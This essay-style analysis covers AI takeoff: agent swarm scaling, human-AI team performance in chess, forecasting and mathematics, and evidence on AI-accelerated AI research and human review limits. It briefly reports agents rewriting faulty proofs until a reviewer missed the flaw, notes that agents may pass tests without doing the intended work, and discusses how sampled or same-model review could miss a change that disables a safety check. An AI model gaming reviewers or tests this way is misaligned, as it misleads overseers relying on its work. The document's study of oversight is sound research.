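In *Swarm Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) estimated how much extra agents speed up a job. He used λ, the exponent that takeoff models use to account for losses from parallel work. With n agents, a job goes n^λ times as fast as with one. For swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, he put λ between 0.5 and 0.7, about what economists estimate for people.

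| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

At λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents finish a job 100 times sooner than one agent but do 100 times as much work in total. Agents communicate much faster than people but seem to lose about as much by working in parallel, which suggests that slow human communication is not the main cause of these losses. Some of the losses may come from tasks whose steps have to be done in order.

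In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much higher returns. In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, so λ is 1. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues (2026), doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so λ is about 1.4. If λ were actually 0.6 and nothing else in Eth and Davidson's model changed, r, the returns to research, would be 40 per cent lower, which could easily decide whether the loop accelerates. However, Ord's estimate is for today's swarms on today's tasks, and AI research may be easier to divide among agents.

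Naam also thinks that adding agents does much less to help a group solve harder problems than to help it work faster. He thinks the evidence from larger teams suggests that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same modest gain or a smaller one. He accepts that the data are limited and that better training could change the result.

The best-known large swarm doesn't show whether more connection makes a group more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. Brown gave the multi-agent method less than a tenth of the credit and said the run succeeded mainly because the model was very powerful. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not paid for an experiment to test this.

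A speedup this large can still make a result possible in practice. If Ord's range applied to that run, a single agent would have needed between one and about six years to do the same work, and a laboratory might never have started a project that long.

There is also some evidence that teams can do things a single agent can't. Understanding AI describes a paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams outscored single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time. On one task, only the team reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. These few examples count against the idea that a swarm is only a faster single agent.

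### Mixed groups and shared mistakes

None of the agent experiments above shows what people add to a large network. A direct test would keep the size of the group fixed and vary the share of people in it. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2017) came close with a game in which groups of 20 had to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched. In some groups, three members were simple bots. When the bots sat in central positions and occasionally chose at random, the typical group finished in less than half the time. The bots helped because their random choices stopped the people from getting stuck, not because they were clever.

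In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity*, Shiiku and colleagues (2025) compared networks of people, networks of language-model agents, and networks that mixed the two. Each network had 25 positions in a grid, and its members repeatedly chose, changed and passed on short stories. The AI-only networks produced the most varied stories at first, but the mixed networks became more varied over time. This supports including people where variety matters, but more varied stories don't show that a group is better at solving problems.

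A simple formula shows why variety matters so much. Suppose n members each estimate the same quantity with the same accuracy, and the group takes the average. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average is only as good as one from this many independent members:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
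| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

The number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the group becomes. Connection can raise ρ, because members who see one another's answers early tend to make the same mistakes, so contact often works best after people have worked alone. The formula applies to groups whose members all answer the same question. When members do different parts of a job, as in the financial analysis, they need to share what they find, and connection helps as long as somebody checks the parts.

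Copies of one model start with a high ρ because they have the same training. Genewein and colleagues point out that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since the agents are usually one general model with different instructions. They think the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from real differences between the agents.

People could be valuable in such a network without being better than the machines. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred copies are worth only about two independent estimates. One person who is as accurate as a single copy, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the copies', would raise the total to about three if the group weighted the estimates well. Even a person whose errors had four times the variance would add a quarter of an estimate, more than any number of further copies could. But a second AI model with different training might do the same,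 so the argument for including people depends on whether their mistakes differ from those of every available machine.

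## Whether people and AI together beat AI alone

A person who makes different mistakes from a machine could in principle correct some of the machine's. The person has to notice which answers are wrong and leave the right ones alone. Since 1998, chess players have tested how well people do this, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on other tasks. On average, the human-machine teams in those experiments did better than a person alone but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better.

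### Two ways for a team to succeed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a human-AI team that outperforms the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for one that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is a good reason for a person to use AI. But if results are all that matter, a hybrid needs synergy to last once the AI is better than the person, because the AI alone would otherwise do at least as well.

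Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the answers and overrides 20 of them. Six overrides fix an error and 14 replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the team scores 90 + 6 − 14 = 82. If the person would have scored 75 alone, the team does seven points better than the person but eight points worse than the AI. A study that tested only the person and the team would find an improvement and miss that the AI does better alone.

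The person in this example has some skill, because 30 per cent of their overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right only 10 per cent of the time, since one in ten of the AI's answers was wrong. But on yes-or-no questions, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

More generally, let a be the share of questions the AI gets right, f the share of its errors that the person fixes, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team scores

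a + f(1 − a) − sa

and this is higher than a only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). The person above fixes 60 per cent of the errors and spoils about 16 per cent of the right answers, a ratio of 3.9. To improve on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 9. At 98 per cent, it has to exceed 49.

| AI alone | Errors left to fix | Team with the same person | Person's effect |
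|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 77 | +7 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | about 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 82 | −8 |
| 98 | 2 | 84 | −14 |

As the AI improves, the person goes from adding seven points to subtracting 14, even though the person's skill has not declined. In the last row, a perfect reviewer could add only two points, but that would still matter if each error were a missed cancer. Real people would probably override a better AI less often, which would limit the damage, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

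### Chess

Vinge proposed chess teams of humans and computers in 1993, hoping they would encourage work on intelligence amplification as admitting computers to tournaments had done for AI. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, took up the idea after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player could consult a chess program and had an hour per game. The match ended 3–3.

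The most famous result came from a 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament, which allowed entrants any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers and four chess programs. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was eliminated before the final, in which the amateurs beat a team led by a grandmaster. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above the two amateurs, a gap at which the weaker player normally scores about one point in 300 games.

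Kasparov, quoted in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, said the amateurs won because they were skilled at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer. This was synergy, since people with ordinary computers beat the best machine available. But the final lasted only four games, and better programs might learn to choose for themselves which positions to examine.

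Later analysis suggests that the teams' lead was already small. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a strong 2013 chess program to evaluate 850 performances from the eight tournaments in this series, held between 2005 and 2008, and a similar number by computers alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching that program's choice of moves, but did slightly worse than the computers on average error size. The computers' advantage there came from one series of long matches between programs, in which they played better than in the official computer championships. The teams probably still had an edge over most computers, but not over every well-run one.

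In 2017 a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. The same year, Kasparov said a centaur with a suitable operator could still beat the strongest machines. One tournament can't prove him wrong, but the result makes it likely that by then, about 12 years after the amateurs' win, human help added little at normal playing speeds.

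People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. In 2005 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel beat Hydra with two wins and a draw in a match that lasted many months. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, explains how a person could still find wins that the programs missed. In one of his games, he reached a position in which a 2014 opening book recommended castling. Programs of the time also favored castling, because White would come out a pawn ahead. Edwards knew the resulting endgame was a draw despite the extra pawn, and found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

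New neural-network programs had nearly ended this by the time Edwards won the 32nd world championship. In 1996 he had won a strong event with nine more wins than losses, but he won the world title with only two more. One of those two wins came from an opponent's clerical error. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* adds that the other came from an opponent who quit the tournament. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

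His best attempt at a real win shows what people could still contribute. In a blocked position against Sergey Osipov, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn by one square. He believed he could force the next advance too, but not within 50 moves, and the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

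People may still add something despite so many draws. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that top players also draw most of their games, yet differ in skill. He suggests matching Edwards and his computers against an unmodified program run by a novice, which would be a much better test than a championship where everyone has similar machines. Still, if both programs play well enough to draw almost every game, a person has few losing moves to correct, as in the last row of the table above.

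### Experiments on other tasks

Chess might be unusual, because its rules are simple and a program can practise against itself millions of times. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers a much wider range of work. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were of types that predate today's chatbots.

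The differences here are in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but fell short of the better member, whether the person or the AI, working alone by 0.23. That shortfall would put a typical team's result at roughly the 41st percentile of the better member's results.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better alone. If the person was, teams beat both members by 0.46 on average. If the AI was, teams did worse than the AI by 0.54. One research group whose work the review describes had tested both situations with the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy:

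| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the review, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the bird result. It would also be a problem for hybrids, because people would be least able to supervise an AI once it was better than them at the task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

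The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 when they chose from a fixed set of options but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, because it came from only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Teams may do better at creative work because it combines coming up with ideas, which people may be better at, with routine filling-in that a machine can do. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance.

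The review required a score for people alone and for AI alone, so it left out tasks that neither could do without the other. This omission matters for superintelligence because a hybrid might show its greatest advantage on those tasks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of their better member by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out the outlying experiments reduces it to 0.20. Generative AI has evidently not enabled human-AI teams to beat their better member.

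Relative to their better member working alone, teams that divided the work did better than teams that didn't. This supports the idea that the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews a complete answer from the AI, wastes the abilities of both. The researchers caution that they made many such comparisons and that the difference may have other causes. It could also mean only that teams that divide the work fall less far short of their better member.

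The new review provides limited evidence about the latest AI. Only 54 of its 451 experiments tested AI alone. It also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. Stronger models would outperform people more often, which should make synergy harder to achieve if the pattern in the 2024 review holds.

The review itself used a new division of labour between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues set the question and the rules, and AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. An AI from a different company checked further samples. It agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. Licklider had hoped that people would set the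 goals and machines would do the clerical work, which in this review included reading the papers.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because nobody can look up the answers in advance. The human benchmark is superforecasters, the people with the best records in past tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

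AI caught up with human forecasters quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September, according to Hindustan Times, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

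A cup is weak evidence about who forecasts better, because finishing first among hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict contests. His caution is more believable because he has an interest in AI doing well. The July result is better evidence than the cup, but it shows only a tie.

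Neither result tests whether a person can improve the best AI's forecasts. That would require forecasts on the same questions from people, from the AI, and from people working with that AI. According to the same essay, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If the people who finished third and fourth in the cup did this, the winning AI beat at least two human-AI teams. But they may have lost because the AI they used was weaker than the winner.

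As with the hundred copies of one model, a less accurate person can still improve a weighted average, but only up to a point. If the person's typical error is k times the AI's, the best average of their forecasts gives the person some weight as long as the correlation between their errors is below 1/k. With a correlation of 0.3, the results are:

| Person's typical error | Best weight for the person | Reduction in the AI's squared error |
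|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 50% | 35% |
| Twice the AI's | 11% | 4% |
| Three times the AI's | 1% | 0.1% |

Averaging human and AI forecasts is safer than having a person override the AI, because the right weights never make the forecasts worse on average. An organisation that keeps records of past forecasts can estimate those weights. But the benefit falls quickly as the AI becomes more accurate than the person, and a 4 per cent gain may not justify a week of an expert's time. The essay estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that takes the author a week.

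AI models can also provide different opinions, as people do. Hindustan Times reports that the best forecasting systems combine models from several companies, which investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. Their developers can also give the AI only the data available before a past event, see how well it predicts the event, change its instructions and try again. A person who remembers what happened can't repeat the test this way. People still contribute to these systems by choosing the data and the method, but mostly before the forecasting begins.

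*Tetlock Among the Machines* lists weaknesses that a supervisor might correct. The AIs can't read some web pages, are sometimes too confident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Its author expects the first problem to be easy to fix and points out that people have the other two as well.

Conditional questions may keep people useful for longer. An ordinary question asks whether a party will win an election, while a conditional one asks how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that about a year earlier, AI did much worse on conditional questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, although they expected it to improve gradually. This is their informed opinion, which they are preparing to test.

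People in the business don't expect the human advantage to last. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, employs the superforecaster Tom Liptay. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, FutureSearch co-founder Dan Schwarz said that Liptay knows "he's not secure in his job" in the medium term. Schwarz has a commercial interest in this view because he sells AI forecasts, though he still pays a human forecaster.

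### Mathematics

In May 2026 Google published *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system designed for mathematicians to work with. A coordinating agent agrees a research question with the user, then assigns parts of it to other agents that search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the results. The user can step in at any time, and the coordinator asks for help if the agents get stuck.

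The system's best-known score does not measure how well people and AI work together, because the developers allowed no user input after the initial question. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19 per cent, so the improvement came from better organisation of the agents and more computing power.

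Mathematicians had not expected scores like these so soon. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author wrote problems for FrontierMath's hardest tier, reports that the best AI scored about 2 per cent when the benchmark began in late 2024. The organisers expected AI scores to stay below 5 per cent for years, but they reached 10 to 25 per cent within months.

In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier without a mathematician's help. Astra took a corrected version of the test, with 43 problems in this tier, which Epoch had published in June after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Google's system took the older version, so some of its failures may have been due to faulty questions. Even so, Astra left only one problem unsolved, so this test can no longer be used to detect a useful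 human contribution.

The evidence about teams comes from mathematicians who used Google's system for their own research. Marc Lackenby gave it an open problem about groups, which are mathematical structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians can specify a group by listing generating elements and the rules they obey. The problem was whether every finite group has a list from which removing any one rule would make the group infinite. For example, a single element a with the rule a³ = 1 gives a group of three elements, and without the rule the group is infinite.

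The system started one attempt to prove the statement and another to disprove it. It produced a proof that one of its own reviewers marked as wrong. When Lackenby read it, he found a "really, really clever proof strategy" and realised he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, the system wrote out a complete proof, and he made the result more general. A final check by the system found two more small mistakes, which he fixed.

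Of these cases, this is the best example of synergy in recent mathematics, and it is a type of task that the 2024 review had to leave out. Neither Lackenby nor the system had solved the problem alone. But nobody tested whether the agents would have filled the gap if left to continue without him, and a stronger model might have done so a few months later. Zheng and colleagues also chose which cases to present, and they acknowledge that other users found the system less helpful.

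In two other cases, the person contributed mainly at the beginning and the end. Gergely Bérczi wrote the system a briefing on several conjectures and included a hint from his earlier experiments with another AI. The system produced proofs of two of the conjectures, which people were still checking when the account appeared. Semon Rezchikov supplied a technical question and the relevant papers, and the system found a short proof, which he checked. He also valued learning quickly that one idea wouldn't work, because he could have spent a week on it.

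Checking may be the more lasting of these jobs, but it is difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that agents under pressure to satisfy a reviewer occasionally rewrote a faulty argument until the reviewer could no longer see the fault. A mathematician might catch it, but the researchers warn that such arguments are hard for people to untangle too. Software that checks every logical step of a formal proof could do some of this work more reliably than either the reviewer or a mathematician.

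### How long people stay useful

Progress since 2025 makes it likely that the period in which people and AI together beat AI alone is getting shorter, but nobody has measured it consistently across tasks. In chess, a program won a freestyle tournament alone 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In mathematics, OpenAI announced its agents' solution of the Navier–Stokes problem four months after Google described Lackenby's partnership. The two mathematical cases involved different problems, and an AI that solves one famous problem alone may still need help with others. In forecasting, AI drew level with the best people only in 2026, so the period in which people can improve the forecasts of a better machine may have just begun.

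The formula for yes-or-no questions shows why faster progress in AI would shorten this period. A person whose ratio f/s is 10 can help until the AI is right about 91 per cent of the time. To keep helping until it is right 98 per cent of the time, the person needs a ratio of about 50. If the AI's error rate halves every year, becoming five times better at telling errors from right answers would keep the person useful for a little over two more years. If the error rate halves every six months, the same improvement would add only about one year.

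Better ways of working together could slow this decline. In his 2018 book *Superminds*, Malone argued for adding computers to groups of people instead of asking where a mostly automatic system still needs a human. He later co-wrote both reviews that found teams did worse than their better member, so it is hard to attribute those results to pessimism about teams. Mixed groups could still succeed where each member does a different part of the job, because experimenters have tested this much less often than having a person approve an AI's answer.

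People seem most likely to add something when they know a fact the AI can't access, or when a task allows slow, deliberate work that extends beyond the AI's planning range. Edwards had both advantages until the programs improved. Lackenby's knowledge of his field let him rescue a proof the system had rejected. He thought the system worked best for users who already knew the subject, and asked what the point would be of having it solve a problem he had "no idea about".

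People also still choose most of the problems. Lackenby, Bérczi and Rezchikov decided what was worth proving, and the forecasting companies' customers choose which risks to ask about. Existing tests don't measure this contribution because they start with a fixed question. Researchers could let people, AI systems and mixed teams each choose a research programme, then ask independent experts years later which had produced the most valuable results. However, the AI systems tested would be out of date by then.

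## Whether AI research with people in the loop is already accelerating

A human-AI team can matter for takeoff without outperforming the AI alone. The feedback models only require that people with AI do AI research faster than people used to, and that they keep getting faster as the AI improves. Laboratories already use AI in their research, so researchers can look for this acceleration now. However, the easiest things to count, such as lines of code, are poor measures of how fast AI is improving.

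### Trials with individual developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent.

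A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119, while the developer believed afterwards that AI had saved 20 minutes. Those models are now several generations old, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant because several later claims about acceleration rest on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result rules out an effect of zero.

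METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

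An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours and the other four to two hours, a saving of 38 per cent overall. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is only 10 per cent. Because of this selection, METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but can't tell by how much. The developers' reluctance to give up AI also suggests that it helps them, although the first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about this.

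### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of reluctant volunteers by using the records of an entire company. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

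AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 as of April 2026. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do, so the size of the later gain is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 per cent, though they may understate an effect that grows over time.

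The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole. The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. The firm set no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

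AI coding tools seem to increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. According to a September 2026 summary from MIT Sloan, releases rose by only 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise.

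Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed between tasks across the economy. With an elasticity of 0.25 and two equally weighted tasks, the earlier formula gives a 24 per cent rise in total output if the AI's part becomes 2.8 times as productive, and only 26 per cent if it becomes infinitely productive. The equal weights are an assumption, but the 24 per cent is close to the measured 30 per cent. If this is roughly right, better coding tools will add little until AI also takes over more of the human steps.

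AI laboratories may lose less of any gain from faster coding before it shows up in results, because experiments don't need customers. Experiments still need chips, though, and a researcher has to decide what to learn from them, which neither study measured.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies, because public benchmarks can't show it. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that, if a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with him. The condition may well not hold, since lines of code can grow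 faster than other measures of the same work. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, lines changed per developer rose about 2.2-fold while pull requests rose about 1.8-fold.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, concluded that Anthropic had shown only "faster coding", entirely under human control. That was a fair description of most of the evidence, but it leaves out a comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers 50 per cent of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Making these decisions is closer than coding to research taste, the skill on which the AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion to depend, though choosing well at a particular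 point in a project is easier than choosing the project.

Anthropic's researchers also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt that figure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, makes the same point about staff surveys. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

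In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index would be inflated if they overrate the work of similar models. That bias could hardly explain the whole rise unless it also grew sharply over the six months.

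Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible because, in Kwa's takeoff model, AI that did 26 per cent of the tasks would multiply the labour available for each remaining task by only about 1.35. Claude's help with work it doesn't lead would raise that figure, but the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

On 6 September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human working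 time.

Agent time measures activity rather than useful work. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, labour would be 4.1 times as large as without agents. In Kwa's takeoff model, with the middle value of α (0.21), this increase in labour would raise research output by only about a third.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure counts a quick correction the same as hours of repair work. It also excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear, where human judgement may matter most.

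Agents have replaced some human help at OpenAI. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

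In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a rare outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. These cases show why counting completed engineering work can overstate how much research AI has done. But two cases can't establish a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

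### How much a person can review

A person reads about four words a second. If 1,000 agents each write 50 words a second, they produce 50,000 words a second, and keeping up would take 12,500 people reading continuously. If the agents run day and night and the readers work eight-hour shifts, it would take 37,500 people. These figures exclude the time needed to decide whether the text is right.

People don't need to read everything an agent writes, because much of it is intermediate work. If only one word in a hundred belongs to the final result, 125 people reading at any one time could keep up, and a large laboratory could employ enough readers for that. Ten times as many agents would require 1,250 people reading at once.

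At the firm that He and colleagues studied, reviewers couldn't keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total had tripled, the number without one roughly quadrupled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, but the steady number of comments suggests that reviewers had little attention to spare.

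Anthropic has run into the same limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The Decoder describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people keep control of its direction. If those 100 people spent an eight-hour day only on review, they would have less than five minutes for each person-day of work in the first case and about 29 seconds in the second.

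One response is to review only a sample. If 1 per cent of 10,000 changes are faulty, a person who checks 200 at random has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one bad change. This takes little work, but about 98 of the 100 faulty changes would still get through. If only one change were faulty, but it disabled a safety check, the reviewer would have a 98 per cent chance of missing it. Sampling therefore works best for common mistakes that do little harm individually.

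AI reviewers can look at every change. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. If an AI reviewer sent people only the 5 per cent of work it considered doubtful, the first example would need 625 readers instead of 12,500. But people would then never see the mistakes the AI reviewer missed. A reviewer built on the same model as the writer is especially likely to miss the same mistakes.

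Automated tests avoid that problem when a program can check the answer, for example by measuring whether new code runs faster and gives the same output. They can run thousands of times without anyone reading the code. They work much less well for claims such as that a training method will still help in a larger model, because testing this properly may require training the larger model. Agents may also find ways to pass a test without doing the intended work.

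With all these methods, people read less and spend more time choosing tests, setting rules and handling exceptions. The system is still a hybrid if those choices improve the results, but not if people merely approve everything. He et al. found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly as human review declined, which suggests that the reviews people stopped doing had prevented few obvious failures. But that share is a poor measure of slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The remaining human reviews also took time. AI-written changes waited about 20 per cent longer between first human review and acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same authors in the same month.

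### Whether the feedback is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, makes a first attempt to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition has three parts:

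- **Returns to research.** They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year.
- **Efficiency to capability.** Past models suggest that software has to become roughly 15 per cent more efficient to raise the ECI by one point.
- **Capability to research effort.** This is how much more effective research effort a laboratory gets from a model that scores one point higher, and almost nobody has measured it.

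If a one-point improvement raises research effort by 15 per cent, that effort eventually makes software about 15 per cent more efficient, which is enough to gain another point. If the increase in effort is larger, the process accelerates without more people or chips, and if it is smaller, each round adds less than the one before.

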